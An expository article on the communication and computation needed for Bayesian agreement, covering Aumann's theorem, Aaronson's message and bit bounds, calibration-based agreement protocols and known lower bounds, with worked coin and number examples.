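# The cost of reaching agreement: communication bounds and tractable agreement protocols

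## Agreement between Bayesians and the question of its cost

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, published in 1976, is about two ideal Bayesians who hold different evidence on the same question. Ideal Bayesians begin with a probability for every way the world might be and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Suppose the two begin with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. Then the estimates must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has seen.

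The theorem describes where a conversation between such people ends, but not how long it takes or how much calculation it requires. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up those two questions in 2004. Since 2024, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta, Aaron Roth and their coauthors have studied them for parties that fall well short of the Bayesian ideal, such as a doctor and a diagnostic model.

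### Private information and common knowledge

Two parties, conventionally called Alice and Bob, both want to estimate the same quantity, which lies between 0 and 1. It may be the probability of rain tomorrow, or any other bounded number rescaled to that range. A state of the world describes everything relevant, including what each party has seen, and determines the quantity's value. Before seeing anything, Alice and Bob share one probability distribution over the states, called the common prior.

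Private information then narrows the possibilities. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students, Aaronson (2015) describes a stranger who is old or young and a man or a woman, with a prior probability of 1/4 for each combination. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. Alice's information gives her a partition, which is a division of the four states into cells, here {old man, young man} and {old woman, young woman}. She knows which cell contains the truth but cannot tell which state in it is true. Bob's partition is {old man, old woman} and {young man, young woman}. A party's posterior expectation is the average of the quantity over the states in that party's current cell, weighted by the prior. If the stranger is an old woman and the question is whether the stranger is a woman, Alice's expectation is 1 and Bob's is 1/2.

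Each party also knows the other's partition, but not which of its cells the other is in. Aumann argued that this assumption does not make the result less general, because a full description of a state already includes how information reaches each person. The common prior is the more disputed assumption. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann granted that strong disagreement between people who respect each other might count as evidence against Harsanyi, but he thought the evidence inconclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

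Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing a fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, yet each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Partitions make this infinite condition computable. We start with Alice's cell, add every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, then every cell of Alice's that overlaps those, and continue until there is nothing new to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in the resulting set S.

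Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. The same argument applies to expectations. Let S be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and is made up of whole cells of Alice's information partition and also of whole cells of Bob's. If Alice's estimate is common knowledge, it is the same in each of her cells in S, so it equals the average of the quantity over S under the common prior. Bob's estimate equals that average for the same reason. Aumann called the observation mathematically trivial once the framework was in place.

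Two parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. Suppose the true state is 1. Alice then gives the event probability 1/2, and Bob gives it 1/3. Alice can work out Bob's estimate because it would be the same in states 1 and 2. Bob can work out hers because it would be 1/2 in every state. But Bob does not know that Alice knows his estimate, because for all he can tell the state is 3, and in state 3 she would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

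### Announcing estimates in turn

Alice and Bob now take turns announcing their estimates. Alice says 1/2, from which Bob learns nothing. Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. Alice says 1/2 again, but this time Bob learns something, because in state 3 she would now have said 0. He rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2, and they agree.

In the standard protocol, the parties take turns announcing their current posterior expectations, and each updates on what it hears. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if the partitions are finite, this protocol always reaches agreement after finitely many steps. As Aaronson explains, an announcement that teaches the listener anything splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, and split cells never rejoin because Bayesians forget nothing. A finite set of states allows only finitely many splits.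 Once the splitting stops, the estimates are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

A slightly richer game, cut down from a construction in Aaronson's later work, has both parties changing their minds. Alice tosses two fair coins in private and Bob tosses one. The quantity starts at 1/2 and undergoes three adjustments of 1/6 each:

- up if Alice's first coin shows heads, down if it shows tails;
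- up if Alice's first coin matches Bob's coin, down if it does not;
- up if Bob's coin matches Alice's second coin, down if it does not.

Suppose all three coins land heads, so the true value is 1. Bob begins at 1/2, since for him each adjustment is as likely to go up as down. Alice knows the first adjustment but neither of the others, so she announces 2/3. Bob infers that her first coin shows heads, because she would have announced 1/3 if it showed tails. He now knows that the first two adjustments both go up, so he announces 5/6. He would have announced 1/2 if his coin had shown tails, so Alice learns that it shows heads and now knows the whole state. She announces 1, and then Bob does too.

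| Stage | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After Alice announces 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After Bob announces 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| After Alice announces 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap stays at 1/6 until the third message closes it, and this would be true however the coins fell. Bob's figure jumps from below Alice's to above it, and then hers jumps above his, so the two do not move gradually toward a midpoint.

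Agreement can take much longer than three messages. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that for any number n, there are cases in which both parties repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) later showed that any finite sequence of alternating estimates could open a conversation between two perfect Bayesians, provided that whenever one party expresses certainty, the other immediately concurs. One therefore cannot tell from a transcript alone how close the parties are to agreement.

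### What the theorems leave unmeasured

The counting argument bounds the length of the conversation, but the bound is of the same order as the number of states, which is too large to be useful. If Alice and Bob each know twenty independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2^40 states, about a trillion.

Counting messages can also understate how much communication and computation agreement requires. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that, for almost every prior, the process reaches in a single step the estimate that the parties would have reached by sharing their information directly. When no two of Alice's cells give exactly the same estimate, her first announcement identifies her cell, so the digits of one real number give Bob everything she knows. The number of bits in the messages therefore matters as well as the number of messages. The parties must also compute the messages. If a state of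 the world contains 10,000 bits, the prior ranges over 2^10,000 states, and an ideal Bayesian must average over that distribution after every announcement.

In *How Long Until We Get Along?*, a guest post on a computer science blog, Aaronson (2004) asked how many rounds and how many bits of communication agreement takes. He hoped the answer would be large. If honest, rational friends had to exchange nearly everything they knew before they could agree, lack of time would explain why they so often don't. He later proved instead that they can agree after a number of short messages that does not depend on how much they know.

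The result is surprising partly because the task differs so much from the usual one in communication complexity, the branch of computer science that counts the bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. In the usual task, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and must find the value of a function that depends on both strings. For a function chosen at random, they need on the order of n bits even to get within 1/10 of the right value with high probability. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* requires only that their expectations match each other, whether or not they are near the truth. For example, if each party holds one random bit and the question is whether the bits are equal, both estimate 1/2 and so already agree, though the true answer is 0 or 1.

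Yet perfect agreement can require more communication than computing the function. Alice can send Bob her n bits and let him compute the answer, but exact agreement requires both to have the same expectation, which in the worst case takes n bits from each side, or 2n in total. Even approximate agreement can require both to speak. Suppose Alice holds a random bit x, Bob holds a random bit y, and they want to estimate (2x + y)/3. If only Alice speaks, Bob knows the answer but her estimate is still off by 1/6, and if only Bob speaks, his estimate is off by 1/3.

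Aaronson therefore works with a looser target. After some number of messages, Alice and Bob are in (epsilon, delta)-agreement if

Pr( |Alice's expectation − Bob's expectation| > epsilon ) ≤ delta,

where the probability runs over states drawn from the common prior. Epsilon is the tolerated gap and delta the tolerated share of failures. Exact agreement is the case where both are zero. In the coin game the parties meet the condition before speaking if epsilon is 1/6 or more. For any smaller epsilon they need three messages, whatever delta is, so long as it is below 1.

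Aaronson considers this notion of agreement, which is approximate and can sometimes fail, the more fundamental one. He argues that the world would look remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100, and end up within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4. We would be far more impressed that they agreed at all than troubled that their agreement was inexact and sometimes failed.

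The definition has two weaknesses. First, delta is a probability under the parties' shared prior, so the guarantee means that both expect to agree when the conversation starts. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the actual state may be one in which they fail to agree. Second, the condition has to hold only at some step, and the parties may disagree again later. Even exact agreement on a number may not be final. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a dialogue in which both parties say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4.

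Common knowledge can also be approximate. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that if each party approximately knows the other's estimate in the limit of a conversation, their limiting estimates are approximately equal. The theorem does not bound how quickly the estimates approach their limits.

### Calibration and squared error

Two ideas from forecasting, squared error and calibration, help measure the cost of agreement, and calibration later replaces Bayesian rationality. The squared error of a rain forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability p they forecast, it rains on a fraction p of the days with that forecast.

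Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, distinguish calibration from accuracy with an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, because the share of wet days among those given each forecast matches the forecast, but the average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, is not calibrated but has an average squared error of only 0.0625. Calibration therefore does not show how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

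An uncalibrated forecaster nonetheless makes avoidable errors. If rain fell on 40% of the days that a forecaster called 70%, replacing 70% with 40% would cut the average squared error on those days by 0.3², or 0.09, with no new knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Calibration is therefore a poor test of expertise, but an algorithm can achieve it without a prior.

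Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* that Bayesians with a correct prior, as in Aumann's setting, automatically meet this condition. In the coin game, Alice first announces 2/3 in four of the eight equally likely states. The quantity in those states is 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which averages 2/3. The squared error, averaged over all eight states, falls from 3/36 for Bob's estimate before anyone speaks to 2/36 for Alice's first announcement, 1/36 for Bob's reply and 0 for Alice's second announcement.

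## Why a short conversation is enough

In the coin game, the two estimates stayed 1/6 apart, and each announcement reduced the average squared error by 1/36, the square of that gap. More generally, if Bob takes Alice's estimate into account and still disagrees with her, his estimate is on average more accurate than hers, and its average squared error is lower by exactly the average squared gap between them. If Alice then hears his estimate and still disagrees, hers is on average the more accurate one. Aaronson used this to bound the length of the conversation. Estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 have a limited average squared error to begin with, and each substantial disagreement reduces it, so Alice and Bob can disagree substantially only a limited number of times.

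### What to expect from the listener

Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If Bob is like most people, she might reasonably expect him to move to 10% or 15%. Aaronson points out that if the two are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, though it may be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows.

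The underlying result comes from economics, where Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that people with a common prior cannot publicly predict the direction in which someone else will disagree with them. To see why, take all the states in which Alice would announce 90% at this point in the conversation. The quantity averages 90% over each of her cells in this group, so it averages 90% over the whole group. Bob learns from her announcement that the true state is in the group, and his own information divides the group into smaller cells. His estimate in each cell is the average over that cell. If we average his estimates, weighting each cell by its probability, we therefore get 90% again. In the same way, if the pupils in a school average 60 marks, the class averages also average 60 when weighted by class size.

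This average covers every state in which Alice would announce the same number, and her private forecast of Bob's reply may differ from it. In Aumann's four-state example, she always announces 1/2 at first, and Bob's estimates, 1/3 in three of the states and 1 in the fourth, average 1/2. If the true state is 1, she knows that he will say 1/3. But if she told him that his estimate would be below hers, he would infer that the state was 1 or 2 and change his estimate to 1/2, making her forecast wrong. Hanson's result holds even if Bob receives new evidence of his own between her announcement and his reply.

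Ordinary arguments are much more predictable than arguments between ideal reasoners. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives an example in which John and Mary both see a car speeding away. John says it was six years old, and Mary says three. Her best public forecast of his next estimate should be three years, but in a real argument she could usually predict that he would say something higher.

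### The gain from each message

Let a be the estimate that Alice has just announced and b Bob's estimate once he has taken it into account. Expanding the squared gap gives

(b − a)² = b² − 2ab + a².

Now take the average of each term over the states in which Alice announces one particular value of a. Within this group a is constant and b averages a, so the product ab averages a². The right-hand side therefore comes to the average of b², minus 2a², plus a², which is the average of b² minus a². The same is true for every value that Alice might announce, so over the whole prior

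mean of (b − a)² = mean of b² − mean of a².

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call a general form of this identity the Pythagorean theorem. If we treat estimates as points in a space where squared distance is the mean squared difference, then a and b − a are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and b is the hypotenuse.

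The mean square of an estimate measures how much information the estimate reflects. Someone who knows only the prior gives the same estimate in every state. Someone with more information gives higher estimates in some states and lower ones in others, which leaves the average unchanged but raises the average of the squares. The identity also holds if we replace b with the true value of the quantity, because that is the estimate of someone who knows the whole state. The mean squared gap is then Alice's mean squared error, so when the mean square of an estimate rises, its mean squared error falls by the same amount.

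We can check the identity on the earlier example of (2x + y)/3, where Alice knows the random bit x and Bob knows the random bit y. Since y averages 1/2, Alice's first estimate is 1/6 if x is 0 and 5/6 if x is 1. Bob can work out x from her announcement, so he then knows the exact answer.

| x | y | Alice announces | Bob's estimate after hearing her | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/36 |
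| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/36 |
| 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/36 |

When Alice announces 1/6, Bob moves to 0 or 1/3, which average 1/6, as Hanson's result requires. The mean square is 13/36 for Alice's announcements and 14/36 for Bob's new estimates. The increase of 1/36 equals the square of the 1/6 gap between Alice's announcement and Bob's new estimate.

If Bob speaks first, he announces 1/3 or 2/3, with a mean square of 10/36. Alice then knows the answer, and the mean square rises to 14/36. The gain of 4/36 is the square of the larger gap, 1/3. So both must speak for any epsilon below 1/6.

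### The bound on the number of messages

Suppose Alice has announced her estimate, Bob has updated, and they are not yet in (epsilon, delta)-agreement. Then their estimates differ by more than epsilon with probability greater than delta, so the mean squared gap between them is more than delta × epsilon². By the identity, the mean square of Bob's estimate therefore exceeds that of Alice's by more than delta × epsilon².

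Bob now announces his estimate and Alice updates. If they are still not in agreement, the mean square of her new estimate exceeds his by more than the same amount. Each further message that leaves them in disagreement adds at least as much again. But the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square cannot exceed 1. Alice and Bob must therefore reach (epsilon, delta)-agreement after at most

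1/(delta × epsilon²)

messages. With epsilon and delta both equal to 0.1, the limit is 1,000.

This proof uses the mean square of the estimate as its potential, and the range of that potential is narrower than 0 to 1. Let m be the average of the quantity under the prior. Every estimate in the conversation also averages m, so its mean square is at least m². The mean square is at most m, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The potential can therefore rise by at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4. Aaronson mentions this limit but doesn't work out the constant, which reduces the bound on the number of messages by a factor of four.

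| Tolerated gap (epsilon) | Tolerated share of failures (delta) | Messages, if the potential can rise by 1 | Messages, if it can rise by 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 25,000 |

The top row uses the standard from Aaronson's example about sea levels, and sixteen messages would easily fit into the hour he allowed. Closer agreement can take many more messages, though, because dividing epsilon by ten multiplies the limit by a hundred. These are upper limits, and many conversations end far sooner.

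The argument does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know. The older proof counted the cells that messages could split, whereas Aaronson's counts only changes in the estimates. A message that rules out billions of states without changing anyone's estimate adds nothing to the potential. If Bob's estimate after hearing Alice is almost always close to the one she announced, they already agree, even if each is still unaware of nearly everything the other knows.

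The argument uses only the averages in Hanson's result, not full Bayesian reasoning. This is why Collina and colleagues could later derive the same bound from calibration conditions.

Aaronson also explains the bound with a random walk. Alice and Bob announce a sequence of estimates, each equally likely, on average, to be pulled up or down from the one before. The steps are about epsilon for as long as they disagree by that much. After T unbiased steps, a walk has typically moved about epsilon × √T. It therefore reaches 0 or 1 after roughly 1/epsilon² steps, and near either end there is little left to disagree about. In Aaronson's experience, some arguments in mathematics and science look like this, with two people arguing at a blackboard and still arguing five minutes later, but with their sides swapped. A political discussion in which each side gradually concedes a point looks more like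 haggling than a random walk.

### Messages of two bits

The bound limits the number of messages but not their length. The digits of a single estimate can encode everything the speaker knows, so a conversation could stay within the bound and still involve a huge number of bits.

Aaronson closes the loophole by adding an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who has the same prior as Alice and Bob and hears every message but has no private information. Alice and Bob can both calculate Charlie's estimate because it depends only on the shared prior and the public messages. Frongillo and colleagues describe it as the estimate that follows from Alice and Bob's common knowledge. Alice compares her estimate with Charlie's instead of announcing it. She says "high" if hers is more than epsilon/4 above his, "low" if it is more than epsilon/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn. Two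 bits are enough for each message because there are only three options.

In the example with (2x + y)/3, Charlie starts at 1/2. Suppose x is 1, y is 0, and epsilon is 0.1. Alice's estimate is 5/6, so she says "high", and Charlie moves to 5/6 because he can now infer that x is 1. Bob now knows the answer is 2/3 and says "low". Charlie and Alice both move to 2/3, and everyone agrees after four bits.

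The proof that this always works tracks Charlie as well as Alice and Bob. Suppose it is Alice's turn, and the gap between Alice and Bob exceeds epsilon with probability at least delta. Whenever the gap is that large, Charlie cannot be within epsilon/2 of both. So either Alice is more than epsilon/2 away from him with probability at least delta/2, or Bob is.

If it is Alice, she says "high" or "low" with at least that probability. When Charlie hears "high", his new estimate is an average of the values that Alice's estimate might have, all of which are more than epsilon/4 above his old estimate, so his estimate rises by more than epsilon/4. Similarly, "low" reduces it by more than epsilon/4. The identity also applies to Charlie's successive estimates, so their mean square rises by more than (delta/2) × (epsilon/4)², or delta × epsilon²/32.

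If Bob's estimate is the one far from Charlie's, it may still be far away after Alice's message, in which case Bob's reply changes Charlie's estimate. Otherwise, Alice's message has brought the two estimates closer together, so at least one of them has changed, and this also raises a mean square. In all these cases, Aaronson's proof guarantees a gain of at least delta × epsilon²/512 for each message from Alice.

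The mean squares of the three people's estimates can rise by at most 3 in total, so Alice can send at most 1,536/(delta × epsilon²) messages. Alice and Bob together can send at most 3,072/(delta × epsilon²). Aaronson did not try to optimise the constant, and limiting the rise in each person's mean square to 1/4 would already reduce it from 3,072 to 768. An earlier version of the proof, in *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004), uses a number of messages of the same order, but each message is a single bit that indicates whether the sender's estimate is above or below the onlooker's.

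The total number of bits therefore has the same form as the number of messages, and it also doesn't depend on what the parties know. It can still be large. With epsilon and delta both at 0.1, the constant of 3,072 allows about three million messages, or six million bits, which is roughly the plain text of a long novel. The guarantee is impressive when the parties know far more than this, or when the actual number of messages is far below the limit.

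### More than two agents

Aaronson extends the bound to N agents with a common prior who can send messages only along the links of a network. Every agent must be able to reach every other, and the diameter d is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents who are furthest apart. One agent sends out an estimate, the others pass on their updated estimates until everyone has received a message, and messages then flow back to the first agent. Repeating this circuit brings every pair to (epsilon, delta)-agreement after a number of messages of order Nd²/(delta × epsilon²). The factor of N arises because each circuit takes a number of messages proportional to N. The factor of d² arises because the route connecting two agents who disagree may have up to 2d links. The difference between neighbours' estimates on that route may then be as small as 1/(2d) of the total disagreement,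 and the progress made by a message is proportional to the square of that difference. In a committee where everyone talks only to the chair, d is 2 and the bound grows in proportion to N. If the members can talk only to their neighbours in a line, it grows with the cube of N. These bounds apply to each pair separately. Getting all pairs to agree at once with probability 1 − delta requires replacing delta with delta/N², which makes the bound N² times larger.

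### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees only that Alice and Bob will agree at some step, so they cannot simply stop when they notice that their estimates are close. Suppose Alice hears Bob's estimate, finds it within epsilon of her own and says they can stop. Her wish to stop is evidence about what she knows, and after Bob takes it into account, he may no longer agree with her.

In Aaronson's solution, Alice and Bob choose a stopping point at random before they begin. Each message raises the potential by at least epsilon² times the probability that the gap after it exceeds epsilon. Since the total rise cannot be more than 1, these probabilities add up to at most 1/epsilon², however long the conversation lasts. If epsilon is 0.1, the sum is at most 100, so on average no more than 100 of the first 1,000 messages leave a gap above 0.1. If Alice and Bob stop after one of those 1,000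 messages chosen at random, they have at least a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of each other.

Alice and Bob can also calculate in advance when to stop. Frongillo and colleagues measure disagreement by the mean squared gap, which Alice and Bob can each compute for every step from the prior and the partitions alone. They stop at the step within the limit where the mean squared gap is smallest. A value of at most delta × epsilon² is enough for (epsilon, delta)-agreement, because if gaps larger than epsilon had probability above delta, they alone would push the mean above that figure.

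Agreement of this kind may still be temporary. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) consider parties who must agree on the best action, and they call an agreement lasting once the chosen action will never change again. They construct cases where lasting agreement takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of different observations each party could have made. With a million possible observations, a party could report its observation in about twenty bits, while the agreement protocol would need on the order of a million rounds. This is consistent with Aaronson's bound, which limits how often large gaps between estimates occur but allows some to come very late.

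The guarantee also measures disagreement by the absolute difference between probabilities, which is unsuitable for some questions. If Alice gives a catastrophe a probability of one in ten billion and Bob gives it one in a hundred, they are within 0.01 of each other, but they would probably disagree about what to do. Frongillo and colleagues proved a similar theorem to Aaronson's for a family of other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which these two forecasts are far apart. The number of bits is again independent of how much the parties know.

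Aaronson had hoped that lack of time would explain disagreement, but he concluded in his talk that there must always be some other reason. An obvious candidate is that people don't share a common prior. Nayebi (2025) argues in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that we cannot expect AI systems to share a prior with every person they deal with on every task, and that even two humans are unlikely to share one.

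If Alice and Bob do share a prior but it is wrong about the world, delta no longer bounds how often they will fail to agree. If the error is mild, so that no state is more than five times as likely in reality as under the prior, the real failure rate is at most five times delta, and they can compensate by allowing five times as many messages. If the error is severe, there is no guarantee, since the true state may be one that both consider vanishingly unlikely.

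The conversation can be very long in such a state. Aaronson notes that one can easily construct examples where each party holds n bits of information and the standard protocol takes a number of steps proportional to n in some state. A better protocol might not help. He conjectured that for some quantities and priors, any protocol that brings the parties within epsilon of each other in every state, with no failures allowed, must use a number of bits proportional to n.

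## How far the message bound can be improved

Aaronson's upper bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to 1/epsilon². In his 2004 talk, he conjectured that some questions need this much communication, and that Alice and Bob can never do better than take turns announcing their estimates. He argues in a later paper that other protocols sometimes do better. It is still unknown whether any question requires a long protocol.

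### A lower limit for every protocol

Suppose Alice receives a whole number x between 1 and 2^n, Bob receives a number y from the same range, and all pairs are equally likely. They want to estimate (x + y)/2^(n+1). Each knows one number and can only average over the other.

Exact agreement on this quantity takes 2n bits. While Bob still considers two values of x possible, Alice's estimate depends on which one is true and his does not, so they cannot agree in both cases. Alice must therefore convey all n bits of x, and by the same argument Bob must convey all n bits of y.

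Approximate agreement takes far fewer bits, but Aaronson uses the same example to show that the number must grow as epsilon shrinks. Fix Bob's number, and suppose Alice has sent t bits. There are at most 2^t things she can have told him, and each leaves him with a single estimate. Hers is within epsilon of it only if x falls in a window containing about 4 × epsilon of all the possible values. Together the 2^t windows cover at most 2^t × 4 × epsilon of the values, so the chance of agreement cannot be higher than that. For it to reach 1 − delta, Alice must send at least

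log₂( (1 − delta) / (4 × epsilon) )

bits. The same argument applies to Bob.

With epsilon at 0.01 and delta at 0.1, each must send at least five bits. Six are enough, because if both send the first six binary digits of their numbers, counting from zero, their estimates always end up within 0.01 of each other. So for this question, the lower limit is close to the number of bits needed. Aaronson said in his talk that on the order of log(1/epsilon) steps are usually enough for "ordinary" functions, and that he had to design a bizarre one to make the standard protocol slow.

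### A disagreement that keeps moving

In his later paper, Aaronson used a different function built on the same idea, and the coin game described earlier is its opening. In the full version, Alice holds n coins, x₁ to xₙ, and Bob holds n coins, y₁ to yₙ. Each coin counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The quantity is

1/2 + 2 × epsilon × (x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + y₂x₃ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1 if the sum strays outside that range. After the first term, every term is the product of one of Alice's coins and one of Bob's. A product of two fair coins averages zero for anyone who knows only one of them, so a party can count a term only after learning the other party's coin.

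| Stage | Terms that Alice can count | Terms that Bob can count |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | x₁ | none |
| After Alice's first announcement | x₁ | x₁, x₁y₁ |
| After Bob's first announcement | x₁, x₁y₁, y₁x₂ | x₁, x₁y₁ |
| After Alice's second announcement | x₁, x₁y₁, y₁x₂ | x₁, x₁y₁, y₁x₂, x₂y₂ |

Each announcement reveals one coin, which settles the disagreement about one term but lets the listener work out another that the speaker can't. At every stage one party can work out exactly one more term than the other, so, ignoring the cut-offs, their estimates stay exactly 2 × epsilon apart until no coins are left to reveal.

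The cut-offs at 0 and 1 limit how long the chain can be, because the later coins would stop mattering if the running total often reached them. The total is a random walk with steps of 2 × epsilon, so for a fixed delta Aaronson uses a number of coins of order 1/(epsilon² × log(1/epsilon)). The standard protocol needs about that many messages, which nearly matches the order of the upper limit. For the function in his talk, he could show only that order 1/epsilon messages are needed when the parties announce their full estimates.

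The lower and upper bounds are much further apart in actual numbers than their orders of growth suggest. With epsilon at 0.001 and delta at 1/2, Aaronson's formula gives a chain of about 1,900 messages, while the upper bound is 500,000 even if we allow the potential to rise by only 1/4. Each message in the chain raises the potential by 4 × epsilon², so all 1,900 together raise it by less than 0.008. The chain is short because a longer one could bring the walk too close to the cut-offs.

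This function also has to be rebuilt for each epsilon. Aaronson avoids that by choosing a small number g and making the terms containing xᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1/(2 − g)), so that they shrink along the chain. The gap then falls below epsilon only after about 1/epsilon^(2 − g) messages. The squares of the terms have a finite sum, so the walk stays in range however many coins there are. With g = 0.1, a single function requires about 1/epsilon^1.9 messages at every epsilon that its number of coins allows.

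### Fading out instead of stopping

In the original chain, stopping early always leaves a gap of 2 × epsilon, because one party has just learned a coin that reveals a further term. Aaronson's attenuated protocol is meant to avoid this by making the messages gradually less informative. The listener gives each new coin slightly less weight than the one before, as if the coins were reported over a telephone line that became noisier during the call.

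Suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0 in k equal steps. At each step, the parties' weights for one term differ by 1/k, which moves their estimates apart or together by 2 × epsilon/k. These k differences are as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 2 × epsilon/√k. A sudden stop is the case where k is 1. Smaller steps reduce the total because each drop in weight adds to the mean squared gap in proportion to the square of the drop. Together, k small drops add only (2 × epsilon)²/k, compared with (2 × epsilon)² for one full drop.

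Aaronson sets k at 8 × ln(2/delta) regardless of epsilon, so k is about 11 when delta is 1/2. The coins Alice reports don't depend on what Bob has said, so she can send all her reports in one message, and he can do the same. By this calculation, two messages of about 11 bits each would replace the 1,900 announcements. For the chain with shrinking terms, Aaronson gives two messages of order 1/epsilon bits each.

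The paper's proof does not establish this saving, however. It creates the noise by replacing some of the reported coins with fresh random tosses, more often as the message goes on. It then calculates the estimates as if each party were weighting the other's true coins, but each has only noisy copies, and the errors in those copies also push the estimates apart. With these errors included, the root-mean-square gap after 11 reports from each side is about 2.4 times what a sudden stop would leave. Changing the noise levels doesn't solve the problem, because with independent noise on each coin the mean squared gap is always at least (2 × epsilon)². A different way of fading out might still work.

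Even without fading, Alice and Bob could finish the chain game in two messages by sending all their coins at once. With epsilon at 0.001, each message would contain about 960 bits. This takes fewer turns but hardly reduces the total information sent, since each announcement in the standard protocol reveals just one coin.

### Agreement in every state

The standard protocol can waste information as well as turns when the parties allow no failures, as a game from Bedaywi and colleagues shows. Alice and Bob each receive a whole number from 1 to k, and the numbers are equal or one apart. Each equal pair is somewhat more likely than each unequal pair, say by a factor of 1.5. The question is whether the numbers are equal.

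If Alice has 5, Bob may have 4, 5 or 6, and the probability that their numbers are equal is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. If she has 1, he can have only 1 or 2, and the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. So when each party names the more likely answer, a party with 1 or k says "equal" and a party with any other number says "different". If both say "different", they learn that neither has 1 or k. The range shrinks to the numbers from 2 to k − 1, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. Two parties with numbers near the middle will both say "different" round after round, and may then switch to "equal" when their numbers are at the ends of the remaining range.

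Much the same happens if they announce probabilities in turn, as in the standard protocol. Each announcement moves the ends of the range inward by about one, and there is always some state near the ends in which their estimates are far apart. Alice and Bob need about k/2 messages to bring their estimates within 0.1 of each other in every state, or 500,000 if k is a million. Two bits would be enough if each instead said whether their number is odd or even, because numbers that differ by at most one are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even.

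The parties need to communicate only because delta must be zero. If delta is 0.1 and k is a million, they agree before exchanging any messages, because only a tiny share of the states lie near the ends.

The standard protocol can therefore be extremely slow in the worst state. But the game does not support Aaronson's conjecture that for some questions every protocol is slow in the worst state. Proving it would require a question with no shortcut like odd and even. If the conjecture is true, guaranteed approximate agreement on such a question takes on the order of n bits when each party holds n bits, about as many as full disclosure.

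### The remaining gap

If some failures are allowed, the lower bound for all protocols is of order log(1/epsilon), and the upper bound is of order 1/(delta × epsilon²). The table compares them at delta = 0.1. The lower figures come from the x + y example with large n, and the upper figures come from the two-bit protocol with the constant of 768.

| Tolerated gap (epsilon) | Total bits that x + y requires | Total bits that are enough for any question |
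|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 10 | 154 million |
| 0.001 | 16 | 15 billion |

A more careful proof could probably reduce the upper limit considerably, but it would not change how it grows. Each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the upper limit by a hundred, but adds only six or seven bits to the requirement for x + y. Dividing delta by ten, which makes failures ten times rarer, multiplies the upper limit by ten but barely changes the lower one, which levels off as delta approaches zero.

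No later result appears to have narrowed this gap for questions in general. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi proves a lower bound that covers larger groups and several questions at once. For two parties and one question, the bound is again of order log(1/epsilon).

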